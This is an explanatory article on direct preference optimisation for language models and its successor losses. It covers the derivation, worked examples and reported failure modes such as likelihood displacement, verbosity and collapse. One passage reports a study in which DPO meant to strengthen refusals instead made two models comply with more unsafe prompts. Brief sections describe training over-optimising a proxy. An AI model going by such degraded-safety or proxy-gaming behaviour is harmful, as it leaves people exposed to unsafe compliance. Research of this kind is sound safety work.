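# Successors to direct preference optimisation: do they improve on the original in large language models?

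## How direct preference optimisation trains a language model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a large language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a judge has marked one response as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the multi-stage procedure that developers were using to turn raw text predictors into assistants. DPO needs no separate model to score responses and generates no text during training, which made it easy to try. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it above all with making it easier to experiment with this stage of training.

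Researchers have since proposed dozens of variants that change the DPO loss, the quantity that training minimises, and most of the papers introducing them report gains over the original. Lambert, however, thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. If Lambert is right, many of the reported gains come from something other than the loss. Readers need to know what the original loss measures and what it leaves out to judge whether this is so.

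### Preference pairs and the reward behind them

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Post-Training*). Because such products are tiny, practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. A response of 100 tokens whose typical token has a probability of 0.30 has a log-probability of about -120, which is ordinary for fluent text, and longer responses nearly always have lower log-probabilities.

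Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on example responses. Good examples are expensive to write, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to produce an expert one. In the standard procedure, the SFT model generates two responses to a prompt and a human labeller picks one, which is called the chosen response. The other is called the rejected response. Today, another language model often does the labelling instead.

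To turn such picks into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a labeller preferring response 1 to response 2 is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, an advantage of 1 gives 73%, and an advantage of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. The DPO derivation relies on this property. The model is an idealisation because a single reward function does not capture two features of human preferences that Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*: preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and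 annotators differ in their tastes.

RLHF first fits a reward model to the labels and then adjusts the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model being trained, and the average is over responses that π generates. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy from before preference training, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over π's own responses, of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards text on which the reward model is unreliable, or settle on a single high-scoring answer.

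Developers usually solved this problem with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that must sample new responses throughout training. PPO holds several copies of the model in memory and has a reputation for instability.

### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective and solve it on paper. Since the KL term is itself an average over π's responses, it can go inside the same average as the reward. Dividing by −β then turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

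log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ].

The denominator is the reference model reweighted by reward. If it were a probability distribution, this average would be a KL divergence, and Gibbs' inequality states that a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The denominator does not sum to one over all responses, so one divides it by its own sum, the normalising constant Z(x). That constant depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on π, so introducing it leaves the location of the minimum unchanged. The optimal model is therefore

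π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best model starts from the reference model's probabilities and shifts them towards responses with higher reward. If one response has a reward 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 1.2 at β = 0.5. Earlier work had already found this formula, but its practical use was limited because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10^500 possible responses that are 100 tokens long.

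The new step was to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β · log [ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x).

The awkward constant is still present, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so β · log Z(x) occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is a preference probability that contains no reward model and no sum over responses. Putting the model in training, π, in place of the unknown optimum and asking for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable yields the DPO loss for a pair with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r:

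loss = −log σ( β · { log [ π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − log [ π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] } ).

Each of the two logarithms is a log-ratio, the amount by which training has raised or lowered a response's log-probability relative to the reference model. Their difference, in the curly brackets, is the margin. Rafailov and colleagues call β times a log-ratio the implicit reward, which explains their subtitle's claim that a language model "is secretly a reward model". They also prove that the substitution loses no generality, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Rewards that differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal model, and each family of such rewards contains exactly one of the log-ratio form. The loss also has a version for rankings of more than two responses, but practitioners seldom use it.

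DPO is equivalent to RLHF only at the optimum. PPO applies the KL penalty at every step, whereas Raheja and Pochhi stress that DPO's constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training. The derivation also covers all possible responses, while training uses only the two in each preference pair. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem showing that losses like DPO's are guaranteed to reach the optimal model only if the dataset covers the responses of every model that training might produce, which no real dataset does.

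The gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, shows the loss at work. For one pair it is

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model π on pairs of responses to the same prompt x, where y_c is the preferred response and y_r the rejected one. For each pair, the gradient of the loss is −β · w · { ∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x) }, with w = σ( implicit reward of y_r − implicit reward of y_c ). The implicit reward of a response is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under π and its probability under a fixed reference model. Gradient descent combines a term that pushes the probability of y_c up with a term that pushes the probability of y_r down. The weight w makes the update larger when the implicit reward of y_r is high relative to that of y_c.

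Each step raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the weight w. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so w is 0.5 for every pair. It then falls towards 0 for pairs the model comes to order correctly and rises towards 1 for pairs it orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

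The method takes a few lines of code, which add up the token log-probabilities of both responses under both models, subtract, multiply by β and apply the log-sigmoid. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once in advance, which Lambert says halves peak memory. The original defaults were β = 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of one millionth, with β = 0.5 for summarisation. Even so, Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that people took until about the autumn of 2023 to find the data and settings that made DPO work well, including surprisingly low learning rates.

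The original experiments were small by later standards. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film-review sentiment, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue, using models with up to 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On summarisation, GPT-4 judged DPO's outputs better than human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. They had hardly tuned β, so they suggested that the result might understate what DPO could do.

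### A worked pair

Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of -120 under the reference model, and the rejected response has 50 tokens and a log-probability of -70. The chosen response has a lower log-probability only because it is longer. Its average per token is higher, at -1.2 against -1.4. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response and compares each sum with its starting value, so both responses begin with a log-ratio of zero.

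Now consider two states that training might reach.

| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss at β = 0.1 | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | -120 | -70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| State A | -118 | -75 | +2 | -5 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| State B | -130 | -87 | -10 | -17 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

In state A the margin is 2 − (−5) = 7, and in state B it is −10 − (−17) = 7. Multiplying by β = 0.1 gives 0.7, so the loss, −log σ(0.7), is about 0.40 in both states.

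State A is what a developer would hope for. The chosen response has become about 7 times more likely and the rejected one about 150 times less likely. In state B, the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less likely (e^10) and the rejected one about 24 million times less likely. DPO's loss and the weight w are the same in both states, since they depend only on the margin. Probabilities sum to one, so the probability lost in state B has gone to other responses, which no labeller compared. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for this kind of fall in the chosen response's probability, which occurs in real training runs.

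The pair also shows what β does. At β = 0.5, the same margin of 7 gives a loss of 0.03 and a weight of 0.03, so the pair has almost stopped influencing the model. At β = 0.1, the margin would have to reach 35 before the loss and weight fell that low. A lower β therefore lets training move the model further from its starting point, so β acts in part as a hidden learning rate.

### Where the responses come from

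The DPO loss does not specify where its pairs of responses come from. Training is offline if the dataset is fixed beforehand and online if new responses are added as the model changes. Data are on-policy if the model being trained wrote the responses and off-policy if something else did. Zhao and colleagues keep these two distinctions separate, but many papers merge them; *Humanline* (2025), for instance, shortens "online on-policy" to "online". Usage also varies on borderline cases. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) counts a fixed set of responses from the SFT model as on-policy, although the model being trained moves away from the SFT model with every step. DPO in its original form is offline, and developers often apply it to public datasets that other models wrote. For such data, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so that the reference model resembles the data's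 source more closely. The same loss can also be used online. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated the model that generates the responses, from never (offline) to every training step (online). With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, offline DPO scored 53.7% on the mathematics test Math500 and online DPO scored 58.7%. Generating fresh data takes more computation and time, but here it improved the score without any change to the loss. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, also found that online training did better, and that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could by itself explain the difference.

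### Reliable gains and frontier-scale models

A variant's gain over DPO is reliable if it repeats across random seeds, tasks and model families, and if the experimenters tuned the DPO baseline as thoroughly as the variant.

Seeds matter because test scores are noisy. Lanchantin and colleagues tested a version of DPO that refreshed its generating model every 100 steps. It scored 35.1% on AMC23, a set of competition problems, against 28.8% for offline DPO, but the standard errors were 5.3 and 7.0 points, so the gap might be due to chance. On the larger NuminaMath test the gap was only 2.9 points, but the standard errors were 0.4 and 0.6, so chance is a much less likely explanation. These errors come from repeatedly sampling answers from trained models, and retraining with a new seed would add further variation.

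A gain on one task may be due to the judge as much as to the model. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare summaries from DPO and PPO, DPO won 47% of comparisons under a simple prompt and 54% under a prompt that also asked which summary was more concise. Human raters preferred DPO in 58% of comparisons. Changing the prompt was enough to turn DPO's narrow loss into a win, and many variants' reported advantages are based on win rates of this type.

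Model families differ in their pretraining data and SFT, so a loss that suits one may do little for another. Lambert observes that the best β also depends on the model and the data. If an experimenter searches over many settings for a new loss but runs DPO only once, at β = 0.1, any difference in results may come from the unequal tuning rather than the loss. Equal tuning is probably the easiest of the four conditions to break without noticing.

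Even a reliable gain on small models may not carry over to frontier-scale models, meaning those with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The leading open-weight models of 2026, whose parameters anyone can download, are this size. In the K-EXAONE 2.0 model card, LG AI Research (LGAI-EXAONE) describes its 750-billion-parameter model as frontier-scale and compares it with Qwen3.5 (397 billion), GLM-5.1 (754 billion) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion). Some releases are larger, such as the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in July 2026. Mistral's Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, and its weights came out in October, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

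In one respect, these totals overstate how much larger these models are than those in small experiments. Kimi K3 and the models on the K-EXAONE card are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion, DeepSeek V4 Pro 49 billion and Kimi K3, according to its model card, 104 billion. The largest model in the original DPO experiments had 6 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 has 66 times as many in total but uses only about three times as many per token. Model size is not part of the DPO derivation, so only experiments can establish whether a change to the loss that helps at 6 or 8 billion parameters still helps at a trillion.

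## What goes wrong during DPO training

Most of the known failures in DPO training arise because the loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios but doesn't fix their individual values, as the worked pair illustrated. Others arise because no margin is large enough to bring the loss to zero, or because DPO sums log-probabilities over responses of different lengths. The mathematical explanations are mostly convincing, but the experiments are small. None of them used a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and some of the worst results appeared only after many passes over the same data.

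### A margin without an upper limit

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability p corresponds to a reward difference of log[p / (1 − p)]. The difference is 1.4 if labellers prefer one response 80% of the time, 4.6 at 99%, and infinite at 100%. At DPO's optimum, β times the margin equals this difference, so no finite margin is optimal at 100%. With β = 0.1, the optimal margin is 14 nats at 80% and 46 nats at 99%. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, and a response that loses one nat becomes 2.7 times less likely.)

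*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty fails when one response is always preferred to the other. A larger β should hold the model closer to the reference model, because it divides the reward difference. But in that case the difference is infinite, and dividing it by any β leaves it infinite. The optimal model therefore gives the rejected response a probability of zero, however strong the penalty is. The penalty weakens gradually as preferences approach certainty.

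Preference datasets often overstate how much people agree. If 80% of people would choose response A over response B, a dataset with one label for the pair records a unanimous preference. Even with three labels, all three favour A about half of the time. RLHF has the same problem in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is less affected in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then fits the labels imperfectly and assigns finite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

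The proof concerns where training would end if it ran forever. The accompanying tests used a program choosing among three or four actions, not a language model. In one test, three recorded comparisons ranked three actions, and after 18,000 steps DPO always chose the top-ranked action at every penalty strength tried. Real DPO runs are far shorter, their updates shrink as the margin grows, and developers can stop them early. The unbounded optimum is a property of the loss, but how much it harms a language model depends on how the other probabilities change during training.

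### Likelihood displacement

By 2024, several teams had observed the pattern shown in state B of the worked pair, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Earlier work attributed the drop in the chosen answer's probability to limited model capacity, competition between many training examples, long responses or the preceding SFT. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by removing nearly all of these factors. Each training run used a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the chosen and rejected answers were one token each. The chosen answer's probability still dropped by between 0.21 and 0.96. The table gives averages over ten prompts,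 using the lowest probability reached during training.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" in several spellings, "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

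When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the displacement was large but harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of "Yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", much of the probability moved to the opposite answer. Models trained without SFT behaved similarly.

A model's last layer produces a hidden state, a vector that represents the text so far, and every token in the vocabulary has its own output vector. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. When the answers are one token long, a DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This changes every other token's logit according to how well its vector aligns with that difference.

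Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely, as an invented example with two coordinates, negativity and emphasis, shows. Let "No" be (2, 0), "Never" (3, 1) and "Yes" (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1). A training step equal to this difference changes the logit of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −4 and of "Yes" by +2. "No" has gained 2 on "Never", which is what the loss rewards, but "Yes" has gained 4 on "No". This happens because "Never" is the more negative word, so moving away from it also moves the model away from negative answers in general.

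Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the chosen token's log-probability falls faster the more its output vector aligns with the rejected token's, and the more the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two. The proof assumes a vanishingly small learning rate and hidden states that training can adjust freely, whereas a real network computes hidden states from shared parameters. The result is therefore best treated as a source of predictions to test on real models.

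For longer responses the theory also involves the hidden states at every position, and it leads to a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖².

H_c and H_r are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response, ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and ‖ ‖² the squared length. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. In every model, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores. In the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen responses became more likely. The number of edits separating the two responses, previously suggested as the cause, did not predict displacement.

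The same study tested whether displacement can undo safety training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. Razin and colleagues then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs, solely to make it refuse. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

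Both models already refused most of these prompts, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers that of the other, and compliance becomes more likely. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose, so with the same loss, the choice of pairs determined whether training made the models safer or less safe. Adding an SFT term on the chosen response also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less. DPO on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models caused no displacement.

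This is a demanding test because the training data contained only unsafe prompts and near-duplicate answers. DPO has improved many models on general instruction following, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign there. But their safety result shows that displacement can be harmful even with on-policy data.

### Why the two probabilities move together

Razin and colleagues explain displacement through the model's internal vectors. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, reach a related conclusion from the gradients alone. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the chosen and the rejected log-probability, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to raise each of them. After one small DPO step on a single pair,

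change in log π(y_c|x) ≈ C · ( ‖g_c‖² − ⟨g_c, g_r⟩ )

change in log π(y_r|x) ≈ C · ( ⟨g_c, g_r⟩ − ‖g_r‖² ),

where C is the learning rate times β times the weight w. The inner product ⟨g_c, g_r⟩ is large when the parameter changes that raise one response also raise the other. It appears in both lines, so neither probability can change independently. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

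Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, C · ‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative. However, the chosen log-probability can still fall, and the rejected one can still rise. For example, if the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen gradient and 9 for the rejected one, an inner product of 2 changes the chosen log-probability by +2 and the rejected one by −7, in units of C. With an inner product of 5, the changes are −1 and −4, so both fall. If the squared lengths are instead 9 for the chosen gradient and 4 for the rejected one, an inner product of 5 makes both log-probabilities rise, by 4 and 1. This is a problem if a developer wants the model never to produce the rejected response.

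The equations hold approximately for any model and any small step, but the size of the inner product in practice has to be measured. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient, which makes both log-probabilities more likely to fall together. When they trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries, DPO lowered both log-probabilities, while variants with an added term that rewards the chosen response's own probability raised that probability.

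Text shared by the two responses is one source of a large inner product. Yuan and colleagues analyse a pair of responses that differ only in one token in the middle. DPO raises the chosen response's probability at that token but lowers it slightly at each later token, where the responses agree, so a long shared ending can outweigh the gain. The result assumes that the model assigns the shared ending a higher probability after the chosen token than after the rejected one.

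They checked this prediction on GPT-2 small with answers about the sentiment of a sentence. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. When both ended in "sentiment", the chosen answer's probability fell, and it fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the words "positive" and "negative" opposed each other, while those for the shared words were nearly the same.

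The one-word result seems to contradict Razin and colleagues, who saw one-token answers lose probability, but the two theorems make different assumptions about which parts of the model can change. Yuan and colleagues hold the hidden states fixed and train only the output layer, in which case the two gradients point in partly opposite directions. Razin and colleagues let the hidden states change, which allows the "No" and "Never" effect. Real training changes both the hidden states and the output layer, and the two experiments used different models and prompts. Using single-token answers therefore doesn't guarantee that they will gain or lose probability.

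### Squeezing and the destination of the lost probability

Entanglement explains why both responses can become less likely, but not which outputs become more likely instead. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) propose the squeezing effect as an answer and use it to explain why running DPO for too long on off-policy data makes even the desired responses less likely.

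The effect occurs because gradient descent, in pushing down one token, raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and the rejected response continues with the 1% token. A step of size 1 that pushes down only this token changes the probabilities to about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The leading token gains about ten percentage points, although the rejected token loses less than one. Most of the gain comes from the two middle tokens, which are plausible alternatives that were not part of the training pair.

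These proportional changes would cancel if training pushed up a chosen token at the same position with equal force. They may not cancel once the two responses have diverged, because their tokens then follow different text. The effect also reaches the chosen response, because the model uses the same parameters for both. The downward push on a rejected token stays strong even when the token is already very unlikely, because the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability, which approaches 1 as the token becomes less likely. This is likely to happen with off-policy rejected responses, which the model would rarely have written itself.

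Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how log-probabilities changed in Pythia-410M after several passes over a dialogue dataset. On average, log-probability fell by 11.9 nats for chosen responses and 26.4 for rejected ones, but rose by 5.9 for the model's most likely outputs. It fell by 27.6 nats for unrelated responses, slightly more than for the rejected responses that training was meant to suppress. Mouiche and Bahi reproduced a similar shift in a simple multi-class classifier, so the effect is not specific to language models.

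The theory behind squeezing is less secure than the entanglement equations. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the analysis used a simplified model with unconstrained features, a simplification similar to that of Razin and colleagues. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis to the model's parameters. It attributes squeezing to the updates that lower the probability of rejected responses, which amplify errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

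### Longer answers and over-optimisation

DPO also tends to make answers longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on two human-labelled datasets in which the chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 against 75.7 tokens in the dialogue data, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries). The trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data. Lower values of β, which let the model move further from the reference model, gave longer answers.

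The summed log-probabilities offer a partial explanation. In the worked pair, the chosen response had 100 tokens and the rejected one 50. If training raised the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.1 nats, the margin would grow by 5, even though the model had not learned to distinguish good text from bad. When the rejected response is longer, lowering every token's log-probability by the same amount widens the margin. This fits Razin and colleagues' observation that the rejected response is often the longer one in the pairs most prone to displacement. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a proof that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and reports that correcting for this cut output length by 10–40% while improving results.

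Park and colleagues found that answer length correlates only weakly with KL divergence from the reference model, so longer answers are not simply a by-product of moving away from it. When they added a length penalty, models trained with a low β wrote answers as short as those of models trained with β = 0.5, but moved further from the reference model and had win rates up to 20 percentage points higher. Evidently, some of what DPO learns at a low β is useful and can be separated from the extra length.

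Verbosity matters when comparing losses because automatic judges reward it. Park and colleagues cite earlier work on 13-billion-parameter models in which win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in an answer. A variant's win rate against DPO may therefore rise or fall with the length of its answers, even if their quality is unchanged.

Length exploitation is one case of over-optimisation, in which training keeps improving a proxy for quality after quality itself has stopped improving. In RLHF the proxy is the reward model's score. DPO has no such score, so it was at first unclear what over-optimisation would mean there. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues addressed this question in a 2024 paper on scaling laws for over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods. The obvious candidates for the proxy are the margin and the model's accuracy at ranking unseen pairs. A study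 from October 2026 measured how far these can diverge from the quality of the text.

### A hidden shift common to both responses

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found that some models ranked responses almost perfectly but could no longer write coherent text. Most of their runs used a loss that scores a response by its average log-probability per token, has no reference model, and trains the model to rank up to four responses. With two responses, it is the loss of SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, without the target margin. They trained Llama-2-7B for three epochs on 5,383 lists of driving decisions. On unseen lists, the model scored the best response highest 99.5% of the time, but when asked to generate text, it repeated the fragment "textt" in almost every sample.

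Repeating the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters caused 14 to collapse. Six collapsed within the original three passes, and the other eight in runs three or six times as long. Twelve of the 14 became fixed on a single token. In Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, most samples cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Llama-3.2-3B stayed nearly as fluent as before, even in a training run six times the original length. Training all the parameters of Llama-2-7B, rather than the small add-on matrices used in most runs, produced the same collapse.

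The cause was a shift in the final hidden states. During training, these vectors moved in nearly the same direction at every position, for every prompt, and for both chosen and rejected responses. Li and colleagues call the average movement the common-mode offset. In four collapsing runs, the offset alone lowered the scores of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. Such a shift barely affects a loss that depends on the difference, so training does little to correct it.

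Part of this can be proved. Like the Bradley–Terry model, the loss doesn't change when the same amount is added to all scores for a prompt. Li and colleagues also show that when all hidden states shift by the same small amount, the loss changes, to a first approximation, only with the part of the shift that lies along one direction. Whether a real offset lies mostly outside that direction has to be measured, and in the runs that collapsed it did.

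Two interventions directly tested whether the offset causes collapse. Adding it to the hidden states of a base model before DPO training made the model collapse, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed Llama-2 model during generation reduced the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. Collapse required the offset to raise one token's logit above that of the token the base model ranked highest. In 510 snapshots taken during training, no token took over most positions before its typical lead had passed that threshold. Passing the threshold did not always cause collapse, as Llama-3.2-3B showed.

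Li and colleagues then compared losses on UltraFeedback pairs. They define a loss's demand as the margin per token at which its updates have fallen to about 1% of their initial strength. In the table, the short runs made three passes over the pairs and the long runs made nine. The last column gives the share of prompts on which a public reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's.

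| Loss and starting model | Run | Demand (nats per token) | Degenerate samples | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2-7B | short | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-2-7B | short | 2.4 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-2-7B | long | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-3.1-8B | long | 2.4 | 86% | 3% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | short | 3.0 | 1.3% | 63% |
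| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | long | 3.0 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | short | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | long | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

DPO at its usual β = 0.1 did not collapse, even in the long training run, though it too developed an offset. Full-parameter SimPO collapsed on both base models, but only in the long runs. SimPO did not collapse when it was applied after SFT, which is how developers normally use it. The long run after SFT still did damage, since the reward model scored the short run's answers higher than the SFT model's but did not score the long run's answers higher than the SFT model's.

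A reference model does not seem to be enough to explain DPO's stability, since Li and colleagues added one to the per-token loss and training still collapsed. They attribute DPO's stability to its summing over the whole response, which lets a small change per token satisfy the loss. That is probably not the whole explanation. They also ran DPO with β as low as 0.0003, which by their formula raises the required change to about 90 nats per token, yet only the per-token losses pushed the offset past the threshold for collapse.

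The lost probability also went to different tokens depending on the loss function. In the DPO runs, 77% of it went to the ten tokens that were already most likely under the base model, much as the squeezing effect predicts. In the short SimPO run, the figure was about 4% when Li and colleagues trained add-on matrices and 10% when they trained all parameters. The tokens that took over in collapsed models had usually started 17 to 39 nats below the base model's most likely tokens, so squeezing cannot explain their rise.

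Adding an NLL term, a common remedy for displacement, hid or delayed collapse in the driving experiments but did not prevent it. Llama-2-7B still moved 71% of the lost probability to one rare token in the long training run. Only 2% of samples were visibly degenerate, so the damage was mostly hidden. The NLL term protects the desired answer, but the rare token took over the positions after it. The term seems to have been sufficient on UltraFeedback, where a short run with it did about as well as DPO, and its answers scored higher under the reward model on 64% of prompts. Li and colleagues prevented the collapse in all four base models they tried by penalising the offset directly, with little loss of ranking accuracy.

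The evidence on DPO itself is narrow, coming from one 7-billion-parameter base model and one dataset. Li and colleagues repeated only their main settings with additional seeds. Nobody has reported the collapse at frontier scale, and developers do not commonly use the form of per-token loss that caused most of the cases.

The most relevant finding for comparing variants is that runs which ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to write worse answers, as judged by the reward model. Across 17 runs of Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, ranking accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.78 with how often the reward model preferred a run's answers to the base model's. A second reward model gave −0.79. The runs used different losses and penalties, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between methods and need not mean that better ranking causes worse writing. DPO, for example, ranked pairs less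 accurately than SimPO but wrote much better text. But the two SimPO runs after SFT differed only in their training schedule, and they show the same pattern. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 67% in the shorter run and 75% in the longer one, while the share of answers preferred to the SFT model's fell from 63% to 34%.

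## Variants built to stabilise training

Researchers have tried to prevent these failures by changing the DPO loss. Some variants set a finite target for the margin, some add a term to maintain the chosen response's probability, and some weaken the downward push on the rejected response. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) classifies losses differently, as pairwise or pointwise. Pairwise losses, such as DPO and IPO, depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while pointwise losses, such as Cal-DPO and APO-Zero, push each score separately.

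In the table, a is the chosen response's log-ratio and b is the rejected response's. State A has a = 2 and b = −5, and state B has a = −10 and b = −17. The margin, a − b, is 7 in both states, so a loss that depends only on the margin has the same value in each. β is 0.1 wherever it occurs. The losses have different scales, so the values are comparable only within a row.

| Variant | Loss for one pair | State A | State B | Added coefficients |
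|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β(a − b)) | 0.40 | 0.40 | none |
| IPO | (a − b − 1/(2β))² | 4 | 4 | none |
| DPO with an NLL term | DPO loss + α · average NLL per chosen token, with α = 1 | 1.58 | 1.70 | α |
| DPO-Positive | −log σ(β(a − b − λ · max(0, −a))), with λ = 5 | 0.40 | 4.3 | λ |
| Cal-DPO | −log σ(a − b) + (a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))² | 9 | 369 | none |
| APO-Zero | σ(βb) − σ(βa) | −0.17 | −0.11 | none |
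| KTO, sum for both responses | 1 − σ(β(a − z₀)) + σ(β(b − z₀)), with z₀ = 0 | 0.83 | 0.89 | two weights |
| Gate-DPO | −log σ(β(a − g · b)), with g between 0 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | threshold and steepness of g |
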